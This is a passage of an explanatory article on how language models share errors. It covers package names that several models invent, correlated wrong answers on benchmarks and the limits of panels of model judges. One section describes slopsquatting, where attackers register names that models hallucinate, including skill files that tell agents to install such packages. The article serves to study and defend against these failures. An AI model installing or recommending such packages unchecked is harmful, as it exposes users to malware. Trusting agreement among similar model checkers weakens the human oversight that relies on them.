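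The paragraphs that models took for real are the closest thing in either experiment to shared hallucinations. Models rejected 77% of the paragraphs by Llama 3 8B but only 32% of those by Mixtral 8x7B, another Mistral model, so some fabrications were evidently much harder to spot than others. Eckhardt and Lee's argument about programs implies that such differences make two checkers more likely to accept the same fabrication than they would be if their errors were independent. The rate at which two particular models accepted the same paragraph would directly measure false agreement, and would be a better guide to the danger than the 86% figure.

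Models' habits in choosing between options still matter for cross-checking, because many checks have models vote among fixed options or judge which of two answers is better. Models that are unable to identify the right answer can still agree more often than chance, so two models may agree on half of a set of four-option questions without having learned anything about the subject. Open questions make accidental agreement less likely. Adding an option to reject the question also helps, but Zhou and colleagues' models chose a different option on 72% of passage questions.

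## Software packages that several models invent

Zhou and colleagues' made-up questions usually gave models four options, none of them true. A model recommending software can instead write any package name. Anyone can check whether the package exists, and a wrong name can do real damage.

### How a model comes to name a missing package

Programmers build on packages, bundles of code that other people have published in a public registry. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Rust programmers use crates.io and call its packages crates. Typing "pip install" followed by a name fetches whatever PyPI holds under that name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) points out that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first uploads.

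A language model that writes code without looking up the packages the code needs may invent a plausible package name. The security company Aikido describes how a model apparently merged the names of two real npm packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift", which did not exist.

### How many inventions the models share

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. Llama 2 wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in the output and by asking each model which packages its code and the original task required. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 19.7% were missing from the language's registry (PyPI for Python,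 npm for JavaScript). The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all GPT models, and 21.7% for the open ones.

To test whether the inventions were random, researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Asking the same model again therefore exposes some inventions but appears to confirm others.

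Different models agreed less. Of the invented names, 81% came from only one model each, although several of the 16 models belonged to the same family. This figure counts each name once, however often it came up, so it gives little weight to the names that models repeat most.

In a replication in April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model named did not exist. Together the models invented 2,282 distinct package names. All five invented 104 of these (less than 5%), but those 104 names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times (42%) that a model named a nonexistent package.

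Churilov also compared the models two at a time, using the Jaccard overlap of their lists of invented names:

J = names on both lists / names on either list.

The Jaccard index, J, is the number of names two lists share divided by the number of different names across both. It is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Two lists of 100 names with 61 in common have 139 different names between them, so J is 61/139, or 0.44. The average for Churilov's pairs of models was 0.22. For lists of equal length, that means about 36% of one model's invented names are also on the other's list. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, 0.34. The two Claude models had one of the lowest, 0.18, so models from the same company do not always overlap more than models from different companies.

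The findings of *WildCode Revisited* (2025) are more reassuring, because newer models make one-off mistakes instead of all inventing the same package. They are based on only 47 invented Python names from five models, though, and Churilov's much larger sample contains both one-off and shared names.

### Rust modules mistaken for crates

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports that the overlap between models depends heavily on the kind of mistake. Zheng and colleagues gave 2,794 Rust tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. They checked every crate in the resulting code against a list of existing crates, and 22% were not on it. The rate ranged from 16% for Gemini to 27% for Claude. Within three families of open models, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

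Nearly half of the missing crates had the names of modules, which are named sections inside a crate. For example, "thread" is a module in Rust's standard library, so code that treats it as a separate crate refers to one that doesn't exist. The models shared these mistakes far more often than they shared the others.

| | Module names | Other missing crates |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct names that two or more models produced | 55% | 25% |
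| Average Jaccard overlap of two models | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Highest Jaccard overlap of two models | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the shared mistakes come from gaps in the training data, while the other missing crates depend more on the task and model. Gaps are plausible for Rust because The Stack, a public collection of code, holds about 40 gigabytes of it, compared with 190 of Python and 480 of JavaScript.

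They did not test this explanation, and it seems incomplete. A gap in the training data can explain why a model fails to give the right answer, but not why several models give the same wrong one. In the Rust case, the shared answer may come from the name of the module, which is real and appears many times in every model's training data. Zheng and colleagues also suspect that models carry over a pattern from Python, where importing a module looks much like importing a package.

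Almost 9% of the invented Python package names in Spracklen and colleagues' study belonged to real JavaScript packages. Churilov proposes that models learn some shared names from tutorials that call a package by an informal name, and form others by applying a naming convention too broadly. The overlap figures can't distinguish between these two causes. In either case, several models could independently produce the same wrong name.

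### Correct code that looks like a shared error

The Rust figures probably overstate how often models make the same mistake. A Rust program that declares "use std::thread" can then correctly call "thread::spawn". Zheng and colleagues' software reads the first part of such an expression, here "thread", as a crate name, and they don't describe any check for the earlier declaration. Some of the "missing crates" may therefore come from correct code.

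Five of the ten most frequent names also seem to come from faults in the software. "Tu32", "thashset" and "ttcplistener" are the standard Rust names u32, HashSet and TcpListener with a stray t in front, perhaps left over from a tab character. Since the same software processed every model's code, such a fault would make the models appear to share a mistake.

Churilov found a similar problem in earlier versions of the 2026 paper, which had counted some correct import names as inventions. Python programmers sometimes install a package under one name and import it under another, as when they install scikit-image but write "import skimage". Rechecking every name in November 2026 removed 26 (21%) of the 121 Python names that all five models had supposedly invented, but only 2% of all the Python names under suspicion.

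The difference makes sense, because good models write much the same correct code. If a researcher marks a correct answer as wrong, most models will seem to have made that mistake together. Any measurement of shared errors can go wrong in this way, and the names that every model produces need the most careful checking. (The figure of 104 shared names already includes Churilov's corrections.)

### What a second model catches

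Suppose a programmer accepted a package only if all five of Churilov's models had named it somewhere in their output. This rule would reject every name that only one model invented, but 42% of the models' references to nonexistent packages would still pass. Asking all five models the same question would probably catch more, because two models may have invented the same name in answer to different questions. Churilov does not report how often models invented the same name in answer to the same question.

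Spracklen and colleagues also asked four models whether particular Python packages were valid, mixing real names with invented ones. GPT-4 Turbo's recall (roughly, the share of names it classified correctly) was 0.91 for names from other models and 0.89 for its own. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 0.78 and 0.82. CodeLlama accepted most names as valid. So these models judged other models' names about as well as their own, and the choice of reviewing model mattered much more. The researchers did not separate out the names that several models had invented, which a second model seems most likely to accept.

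Agreement between models is a much better sign for academic references than for software packages. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 of them against three scholarly databases. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% had no confirmed match.

| Models that gave the title | Titles that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
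| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

Different models probably invent the same package names because the names are short. Many are just one or two stock words, whereas two models that each make up a ten-word title will rarely make up the same one.

Naser's scoring exaggerates the contrast. More than half of the references counted as hallucinated fell just short of a confirmed match. A model with web search checked 75 references in that range and found 71 genuine. Many titles that only one model gave may therefore be slightly garbled versions of real ones, and a garbled title seldom matches another model's wording. The models also favoured famous works. The typical confirmed reference had several hundred citations or more, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. Keeping only the titles that several models agreed on would therefore exclude many real but obscure papers.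 A confirmed match also shows that the work exists but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

### When someone registers the name

A programmer can check whether a package exists by looking up its name in the registry instead of asking a second model. Because this external check doesn't use a model to verify the name, it catches a missing package even if every model invented the same name.

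Looking up a package to see whether it exists stops working as a check once somebody publishes one under the invented name, because the lookup then finds it. An attacker can collect names that models often invent, upload malicious code under one of them, and wait for a model to recommend it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker, but one that it invents every time can reach many people. If several companies' models invent the same name, a single upload reaches the users of all of them.

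*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen, a security researcher, registered one such name, react-codeshift, in January 2026 before anyone else did. Eriksen had found the name in 237 GitHub repositories, in skill files (written instructions for AI agents) that told agents to install the package. The package Eriksen registered was empty, but it still received downloads. Aikido traced the name to a single batch of 47 skill files that a model had written and that people then copied and translated. An agent that read one of the copies could try to install react-codeshift even if its own model would never have invented the name.

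Attackers have begun to use similar names on a larger scale. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that a hacking campaign published almost 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, under plausible names like those that models make up. The packages installed one program to control the victim's computer remotely and another to steal data. The resemblance alone doesn't show that a model had ever suggested these names.

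In the six months after Churilov's experiment, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, so a registry lookup at the end of that period would still have caught the other 99%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. An early list of the names that all five models shared was accidentally public during those months. People registered those names no more often than the others, though the numbers were too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had contained malware before the registries removed them.

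A lookup is less useful when the suggested name is already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a test of coding models that run on a user's own computer. A classifier flagged 179 of their package recommendations as hallucinated. About half were on PyPI, flagged because their descriptions or other details looked suspicious. One was "pil", which a model might easily suggest to someone who needs the image library Pillow. Not all of these packages are traps, and at least one, taskgraph, may be a real Mozilla project. But a lookup would have passed all of them, because it shows only that a package exists, not that it is the one the programmer needs. Spracklen and colleagues think a list of well-known packages would work better, though they consider it crude, and it would need constant updating.

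## Wrong answers shared by hundreds of models

Package names test only a narrow range of the errors that models share. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice exams, because public leaderboards publish each model's answer to every question. Two 2025 studies used these records to compare hundreds of models, and later papers often cite them as evidence that models from different companies make the same errors. A 2026 critique argues that much of the overlap could come from the questions instead of the models.

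### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from two leaderboards. The leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, covered 349 models after filtering, on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models, many of them proprietary, on 14,042 four-option questions in subjects from astronomy to law.

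Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option. Two models that picked at random from the wrong options would match one time in three on HELM and about one time in eight on Hugging Face, where a typical question has nine wrong options.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
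|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Pairs that matched more often than the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A user who chose these two because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

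The researchers then estimated how much each shared feature adds to two models' agreement, holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, sharing a company adds 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture adds 8, while a large difference in size lowers agreement slightly. On HELM, where the size and architecture of many models were unknown, sharing a company adds only 2 points.

Accuracy has a larger effect on HELM than on Hugging Face. For two models from different companies on HELM, the regression predicts 52% agreement if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy, 60% if both are average, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above. On Hugging Face the figures are 39%, 40% and 45%. The most accurate models, which people would most want to combine, are therefore the ones whose mistakes match most often. These estimates are less precise than their small published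 standard errors suggest, because the 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face come from only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs.

### A measure of similarity that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a more elaborate measure they devised to study how models judge and train one another. They started from error consistency, an older measure for comparing image classifiers with people. Error consistency corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, but counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

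Suppose two models answer ten four-option questions. Both are right on five, each is right on one that the other gets wrong, and both are wrong on three. Their observed agreement is 0.8. Each is 60% accurate, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Error consistency is therefore (0.8 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

This score is the same whether the models gave matching or different wrong answers to the three questions they both missed. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts only matching answers as agreement. Its estimate of chance agreement is also lower, because two models that err independently will often pick different wrong options. With three wrong options per question, chance agreement falls to 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or about 0.41.

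| The three questions that both models miss | Observed agreement | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer each time | 0.8 for both measures | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Different wrong answers each time | 0.8 for error consistency, 0.5 for CAPA | 0.58 | 0.15 |

The full version of CAPA replaces each model's choice with the probabilities the model gives to all the options. Observed agreement on a question becomes the sum, over the options, of p₁(o) × p₂(o), which is the probability that two answers match when one is drawn at random from each model's distribution. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices differ, but the observed agreement is 0.50 instead of zero. The formula for chance agreement uses the average probability a model gives to the correct option instead of the model's accuracy.

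CAPA uses the models' probabilities, so it is sensitive to their confidence. Two identical models that assign 70% to the right answer on every question and spread the rest evenly would score 0, whereas two identical models that always assign 100% to one option, and are sometimes wrong, would score 1. More capable models might therefore look more alike just because they are more confident. The trend that Goel and colleagues report doesn't depend on this effect, because it also appears when they use only the models' top choices.

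To find that trend, Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, both on MMLU-Pro (the exam questions that Kim and colleagues also took from Hugging Face) and on a set of 23 reasoning tasks. The trend held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and was steeper among models post-trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data for post-training.

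Goel and colleagues also tested Falcon3 Mamba, which processes text without the attention mechanism that most language models use. Its instruction-following version had a CAPA of about 0.06 with comparable Llama and Mistral models, while a Falcon3 model of the standard design had a CAPA of 0.16 to 0.17 with them. The researchers doubt that changing the architecture is enough to make models differ, since the two Falcon3 models still had a CAPA of 0.11 with each other. Their figures are more encouraging than this conclusion, but they come from a single unusual model, and the Llama and Mistral models were matched in accuracy to Falcon3 Mamba, not to the standard Falcon3 model.

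### How much agreement hard questions explain

Any claim that models agree too much needs a null model, which is an assumption about how often independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assumed that a model that errs picks a wrong option at random. Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy but treated every wrong option as equally likely. Neither baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had shown that such differences in difficulty are enough to make independently written programs fail together.

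Wrong options also differ in appeal, which can greatly increase how often models agree. If one wrong option in every four-option question attracts 75% of the wrong answers and the other two split the rest, two models that err independently will choose the same one 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the HELM average.

Goel and colleagues had separately sorted questions by difficulty, measured by how many models got them right, and found about the same average CAPA at every level, with a slight rise on the hardest. So the similarity isn't confined to hard questions, but this check still assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting.

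Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, put difficulty into the null model itself. ("Monoculture" is their term for models agreeing more than independent ones would, and Garg is also an author of Kim and colleagues' paper.) They used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams. It gives the probability that model j is right on item i as

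Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ is how strongly success on the item depends on ability. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. Once these values are fixed, the null model treats the language models as independent. Jo and colleagues subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlated the differences for each pair of models. A positive correlation means the pair agrees more than ability and difficulty predict.

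They treated each pairing of a question with an answer option as a separate item, giving 56,168 items for HELM. A model gets an item right by choosing the option if it is correct or by not choosing it if it is wrong. A wrong option that many models choose therefore counts as a difficult item, so the null model already accounts for its popularity.

When Jo and colleagues assumed all items were equally difficult, they found strong correlations, much as the 2025 studies had. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank on both leaderboards and some became slightly negative. Little correlation remained on HELM. Scoring whole questions instead of options gave similar results.

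This means that a given pair of HELM's models shares few errors beyond those that the whole set tends to make. When both models in a pair are wrong, they still give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

### How similar models can look independent

Nobody knows the difficulty of a question in advance, so the method has to estimate it from the models' own answers. Suppose the only two models in a study are identical. They are both right or both wrong on every question, so the method classifies each question as very easy or very hard. Difficulty then explains all their agreement, and the two models look independent even though they are identical.

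Jo and colleagues showed that this happens with real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, which probably have much in common, the correlations looked like noise. As they added other companies' models, the estimated difficulties became less extreme and the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible.

In a more controlled version, Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests appeared uncorrelated when analysed alone. Their similarity became visible once the researchers added the other kinds of model and, finally, 25 simulated models that were right or wrong at random.

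The weak correlations on HELM therefore have two possible explanations. The models may have little in common except that the same questions are hard for them, or they may all be so alike that their shared errors look like difficulty. If every model had learned the same wrong answer to a question, the method would record the question as hard. Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation is right.

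They also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any agreement. The proof gives each question a hidden type that lists which models answer it correctly. With three models, there are 2³ = 8 possible types, from all right to all wrong. Once the type is known, each model's result is fixed, so the results can't be correlated. If each type is as common as the matching pattern of results in the data, the null model reproduces the data exactly while treating the models as independent within each type.

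Such a null model is useless as an explanation, because a question's type only restates what happened. Less extreme versions have the same tendency, though. When Jo and colleagues gave each language model up to 64 abilities instead of one, the leftover correlations on both leaderboards moved towards zero. Statistics alone can't determine how far to extend the null model, so a researcher has to decide which causes of agreement count as ordinary and which count as the similarity being studied.

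Jo and colleagues made that decision for the Hugging Face leaderboard. When they gave each model two abilities, the models formed two clusters, which seemed to follow model families and developers rather than strengths in different subjects. Shared origin is one of the things a study of similarity should detect, so they left the second ability out of the null model. They conclude that models on Hugging Face share more errors than difficulty explains.

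### When the answer key is wrong

When an answer key is wrong, correct answers can look like a shared mistake, as some correct import names did in Churilov's early results. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example from MMLU, the exam that HELM uses. The question asks which biotic, or living, factor could affect a population's growth. The key lists destruction of the ozone layer, but the right answer is a sudden reduction in animal food.

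*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that about 6.7% of MMLU's answer keys are wrong. Errors at that rate can make accurate models seem much more correlated than they are. If 67 of 1,000 four-option questions have a faulty key, two independent models that each know the true answer 90% of the time will both be marked wrong on about 63 of those 67, and will give the same answer in 54 of those cases. On the other 933 questions, both will be wrong about nine times and give the same answer in three. The models therefore give the same answer in about 80% of the cases where both are marked wrong, although they have no tendency to make the same mistakes.

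| True accuracy of each model | Matching "errors" with no faulty keys | With 3.35% faulty | With 6.7% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| 70% | 33% | 40% | 45% |
| 90% | 33% | 74% | 80% |

This calculation assumes that each faulty question has one correct option that the key fails to mark. Some faulty questions have several defensible answers or none, so the real effect is probably smaller. Even so, faulty keys would make better models seem to share more errors, which is the trend in both 2025 studies. They probably don't explain the whole overlap, because for models that are right 70% of the time, they would raise the matching rate to 45% at most, compared with HELM's 60%.

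Item response theory would classify many of these questions as very hard, and as ones that better models get wrong more often. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the method to find mislabelled questions, and reports that answer-key errors in MMLU-Pro have carried over into later benchmarks. Some of the agreement that Jo and colleagues attribute to difficulty may therefore be agreement on correct answers that the key marks wrong.

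When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong or the models may share a mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes a search for faulty keys using three models that answer questions about images. On 134 of 1,500 questions (8.9%), every usable answer was the same and differed from the key. That is close to the error rate found when people relabelled the questions. But when two of these models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. The paper therefore treats the 134 questions only as candidates. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspicious science questions, which found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed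 the same wrong option twice.

The same problem arises whenever researchers measure several models against one imperfect standard. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the scores with human ratings. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies. But if a human rater was too generous to one candidate, every model would appear too harsh on that candidate, which would raise the correlation.

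Models' errors are extremely correlated when they forecast real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. But forecasters can have identical errors without making a mistake. This happens, for example, if they all give a 70% chance to events that happen 70% of the time. A better comparison would have people and models forecast the same events.

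A shared preference for certain answer letters can also cause models to make the same errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that this preference was the strongest pattern in their results apart from overall skill. It came mainly from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unlikely to explain many of the errors that the best models share.

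### Newer models and questions without options

Most of the models in the leaderboard studies date from 2024 or earlier. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models available in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a subset of 15, the average error correlation between pairs of models was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. These figures aren't adjusted for question difficulty, but they show that newer models still tend to miss the same questions.

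Chen also measured the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every model in a pool is wrong.

| Test | Questions | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 67 models | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming, 18 models | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science with four options, 52 models | 130 | 0 |
| The same kind of science question without options | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

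For the last row, Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and had five language models grade the written answers. At least one model had answered each of these questions correctly with the options. Average accuracy fell from 66% with the options to 51% without them.

Lucky guesses probably explain much of this difference. If all 52 models guessed independently on a four-option question, the chance that none would be right is about one in three million. A multiple-choice exam can therefore hide the fact that no model knows the answer. The counts of missed questions are small, and some of the failures may be grading errors. Chen notes that automatic grading in the mathematics and programming tests can penalise wordy answers.

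When every model is wrong on an open question, their answers may still differ, as the three invented titles for Kalai's dissertation did. The all-wrong rate doesn't measure how often the wrong answers match and so would mislead a user who compared them.

### Would a different model help?

Two models may give the same wrong answer because they have a common origin or because almost any model would get the question wrong in the same way. Either way, a person who trusts the answer because the models agree is misled, but the remedy depends on the cause. In the first case, replacing one model with an unrelated one should expose more of their errors. In the second, another model of the same accuracy will probably make the same mistake, so the user needs a more accurate model or an external check.

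Choosing a model from another company seems to help only a little. In Chen's subset of 15 models, the error correlation on the easier tests was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open models to read their judgements of whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second way of reading the judgements, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

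False agreement varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Part of that range reflects accuracy, since two accurate models have fewer errors to share. A user with labelled test questions would therefore do better to measure candidate pairs directly than to choose them by company.

Without such questions, the models' writing may help predict which models share wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. It measured how much better a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately, which indicates how many patterns the texts share. On all ten exams tested, pairs that wrote more differently chose the same wrong answer less often, even among pairs with similar accuracy whose answers were equally close in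 meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22.

Tieman and Markou's null model lies between those of the 2025 studies and that of Jo and colleagues. To estimate how often two models would match by chance, they used the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to the same questions. This accounts for tempting wrong options, but not for models missing some questions more often than others. However, two models' style on unrelated prompts predicts the remaining overlap, which would be hard to explain if the questions alone caused it. Some of the overlap therefore seems specific to particular pairs of models, and choosing the pair carefully can reduce it. In majority votes, groups of five models that they selected for their different writing styles gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

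## Votes and panels of model judges

The apparent gain from a vote among models depends on which single model is the baseline. A panel usually beats its average member, but panels of language models have rarely beaten their best member by much, even when no model sees another's answer.

### Three small judges against one large one

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for panels of model judges. Others had already proposed using several large models as judges, but researchers usually used GPT-4 alone to grade answers. Verga and colleagues replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each separately marked answers to factual questions as right or wrong, and the majority decided. The researchers then used Cohen's kappa to compare the verdicts with those of human graders.

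| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all three sets of questions, and it cost seven to eight times less. On two of the three, it also agreed with people slightly more than its best member did. The panel also kept any single model's preferences from dominating. When GPT-4 was the only judge of the chatbots, it ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters had ranked that version fourth.

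Part of GPT-4's disadvantage came from the prompt. On Natural Questions, telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap. The judges were also given a reference answer, so they only had to decide whether two answers matched. A factual error that all three shared could do little harm in that task. People who cross-check a model's claims usually have no reference answer.

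### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli tested a larger panel without reference answers. Its nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was natural language inference. In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two observations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if its answer differed from the most common label.

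On 1,000 MNLI items, the errors of nine model judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If the judges had erred independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label, so unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time.

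| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of the nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes of ten simulated people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel did about as well as its best judge on MNLI and clearly worse on the other two datasets. This comparison puts the panel at a disadvantage, because Kohli used the correct labels to identify the best judge. Someone without labelled items would have to guess which judge was best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would be on average.

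Kohli simulated the human figures by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 for each item and treating them as the votes of ten people. These simulated people err together only because some items are more ambiguous than others. In a real group, some people may also share habits of judgement across items, which this method can't reproduce. The human advantage may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

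Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average error correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94, while rewording the prompt or reordering the labels hardly changed it. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised it by 0.2 points.

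Kohli's prediction for independent judges accounts only roughly for item difficulty. Kohli sorts the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, which explains 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy on MNLI. Using ten groups explains 13.5%. Jo and colleagues instead estimate each item's difficulty from the models' own answers. Their method would probably attribute more of the gap to difficulty, because some items may be easy for people but hard for models. That would change the explanation of the shared errors but not the panel's accuracy, which is only 72%.

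### Errors and minority opinions

Many of the "errors" in this experiment are minority opinions. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the most ambiguous third of the dataset. On 22 of them, no label had the support of more than half of the people. On average, 35% of people had chosen the same answer as the panel. If 48 people choose "neither" and 45 choose "contradicts", a unanimous panel vote for "contradicts" counts as a shared error, but it would be odd to call it a hallucination.

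Ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also tested them on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the correct answers are fixed, and found they were worth 1.99 votes. Since the panel was right on 92.7% of the RewardBench items, a small number of faulty labels could account for a good part of its remaining errors, as with the exam questions in the previous section.

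Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three datasets with 32 newer judges from ten providers. By Kohli's measure, these were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than the original nine. Li and colleagues then replaced the single correct label with the full spread of human opinion. Let h be the share of people who choose a given label and p the share of judges who choose it. The panel's error on an item is the sum of (p − h)² over the labels. A random sample of m people would have an average error of (1 − Σh²)/m on the same item. Setting the two equal gives the number of people the panel is worth:

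m = (1 − Σh²) / Σ(p − h)²,

where the top and bottom are each averaged over all items. The 32 judges were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar judges would raise these figures to no more than 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

This measure penalises a panel for agreeing even when it agrees on the most common label. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, and all 32 judges choose the first. The numerator is 0.54 and the denominator is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26, so the panel is worth only 2.1 people although its vote is correct by Kohli's standard. The measure suits a researcher who wants to know how opinion divides, but it does not measure how often the panel is wrong, which is what someone checking a fact needs to know.

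### Questions that every model gets wrong

A system that takes its final answer from one of several models will be wrong whenever all of them are wrong. As Chen points out, its accuracy therefore can't exceed one minus the all-wrong rate, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This limit applies to voting, to routers that pick a model for each question, and to systems that start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one if its confidence appears low. A system that composes a new answer from several models' answers can in principle do better.

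With three or more models, the correlations between pairs of models' errors aren't enough to determine how often all the models are wrong together. Chen proves this with an example in which three models are each wrong half the time. Here are two ways their errors could fall on four equally common questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong, case A | Models that are wrong, case B |
|---|---|---|
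| 1 | None | First |
| 2 | First and second | Second |
| 3 | First and third | Third |
| 4 | Second and third | All three |

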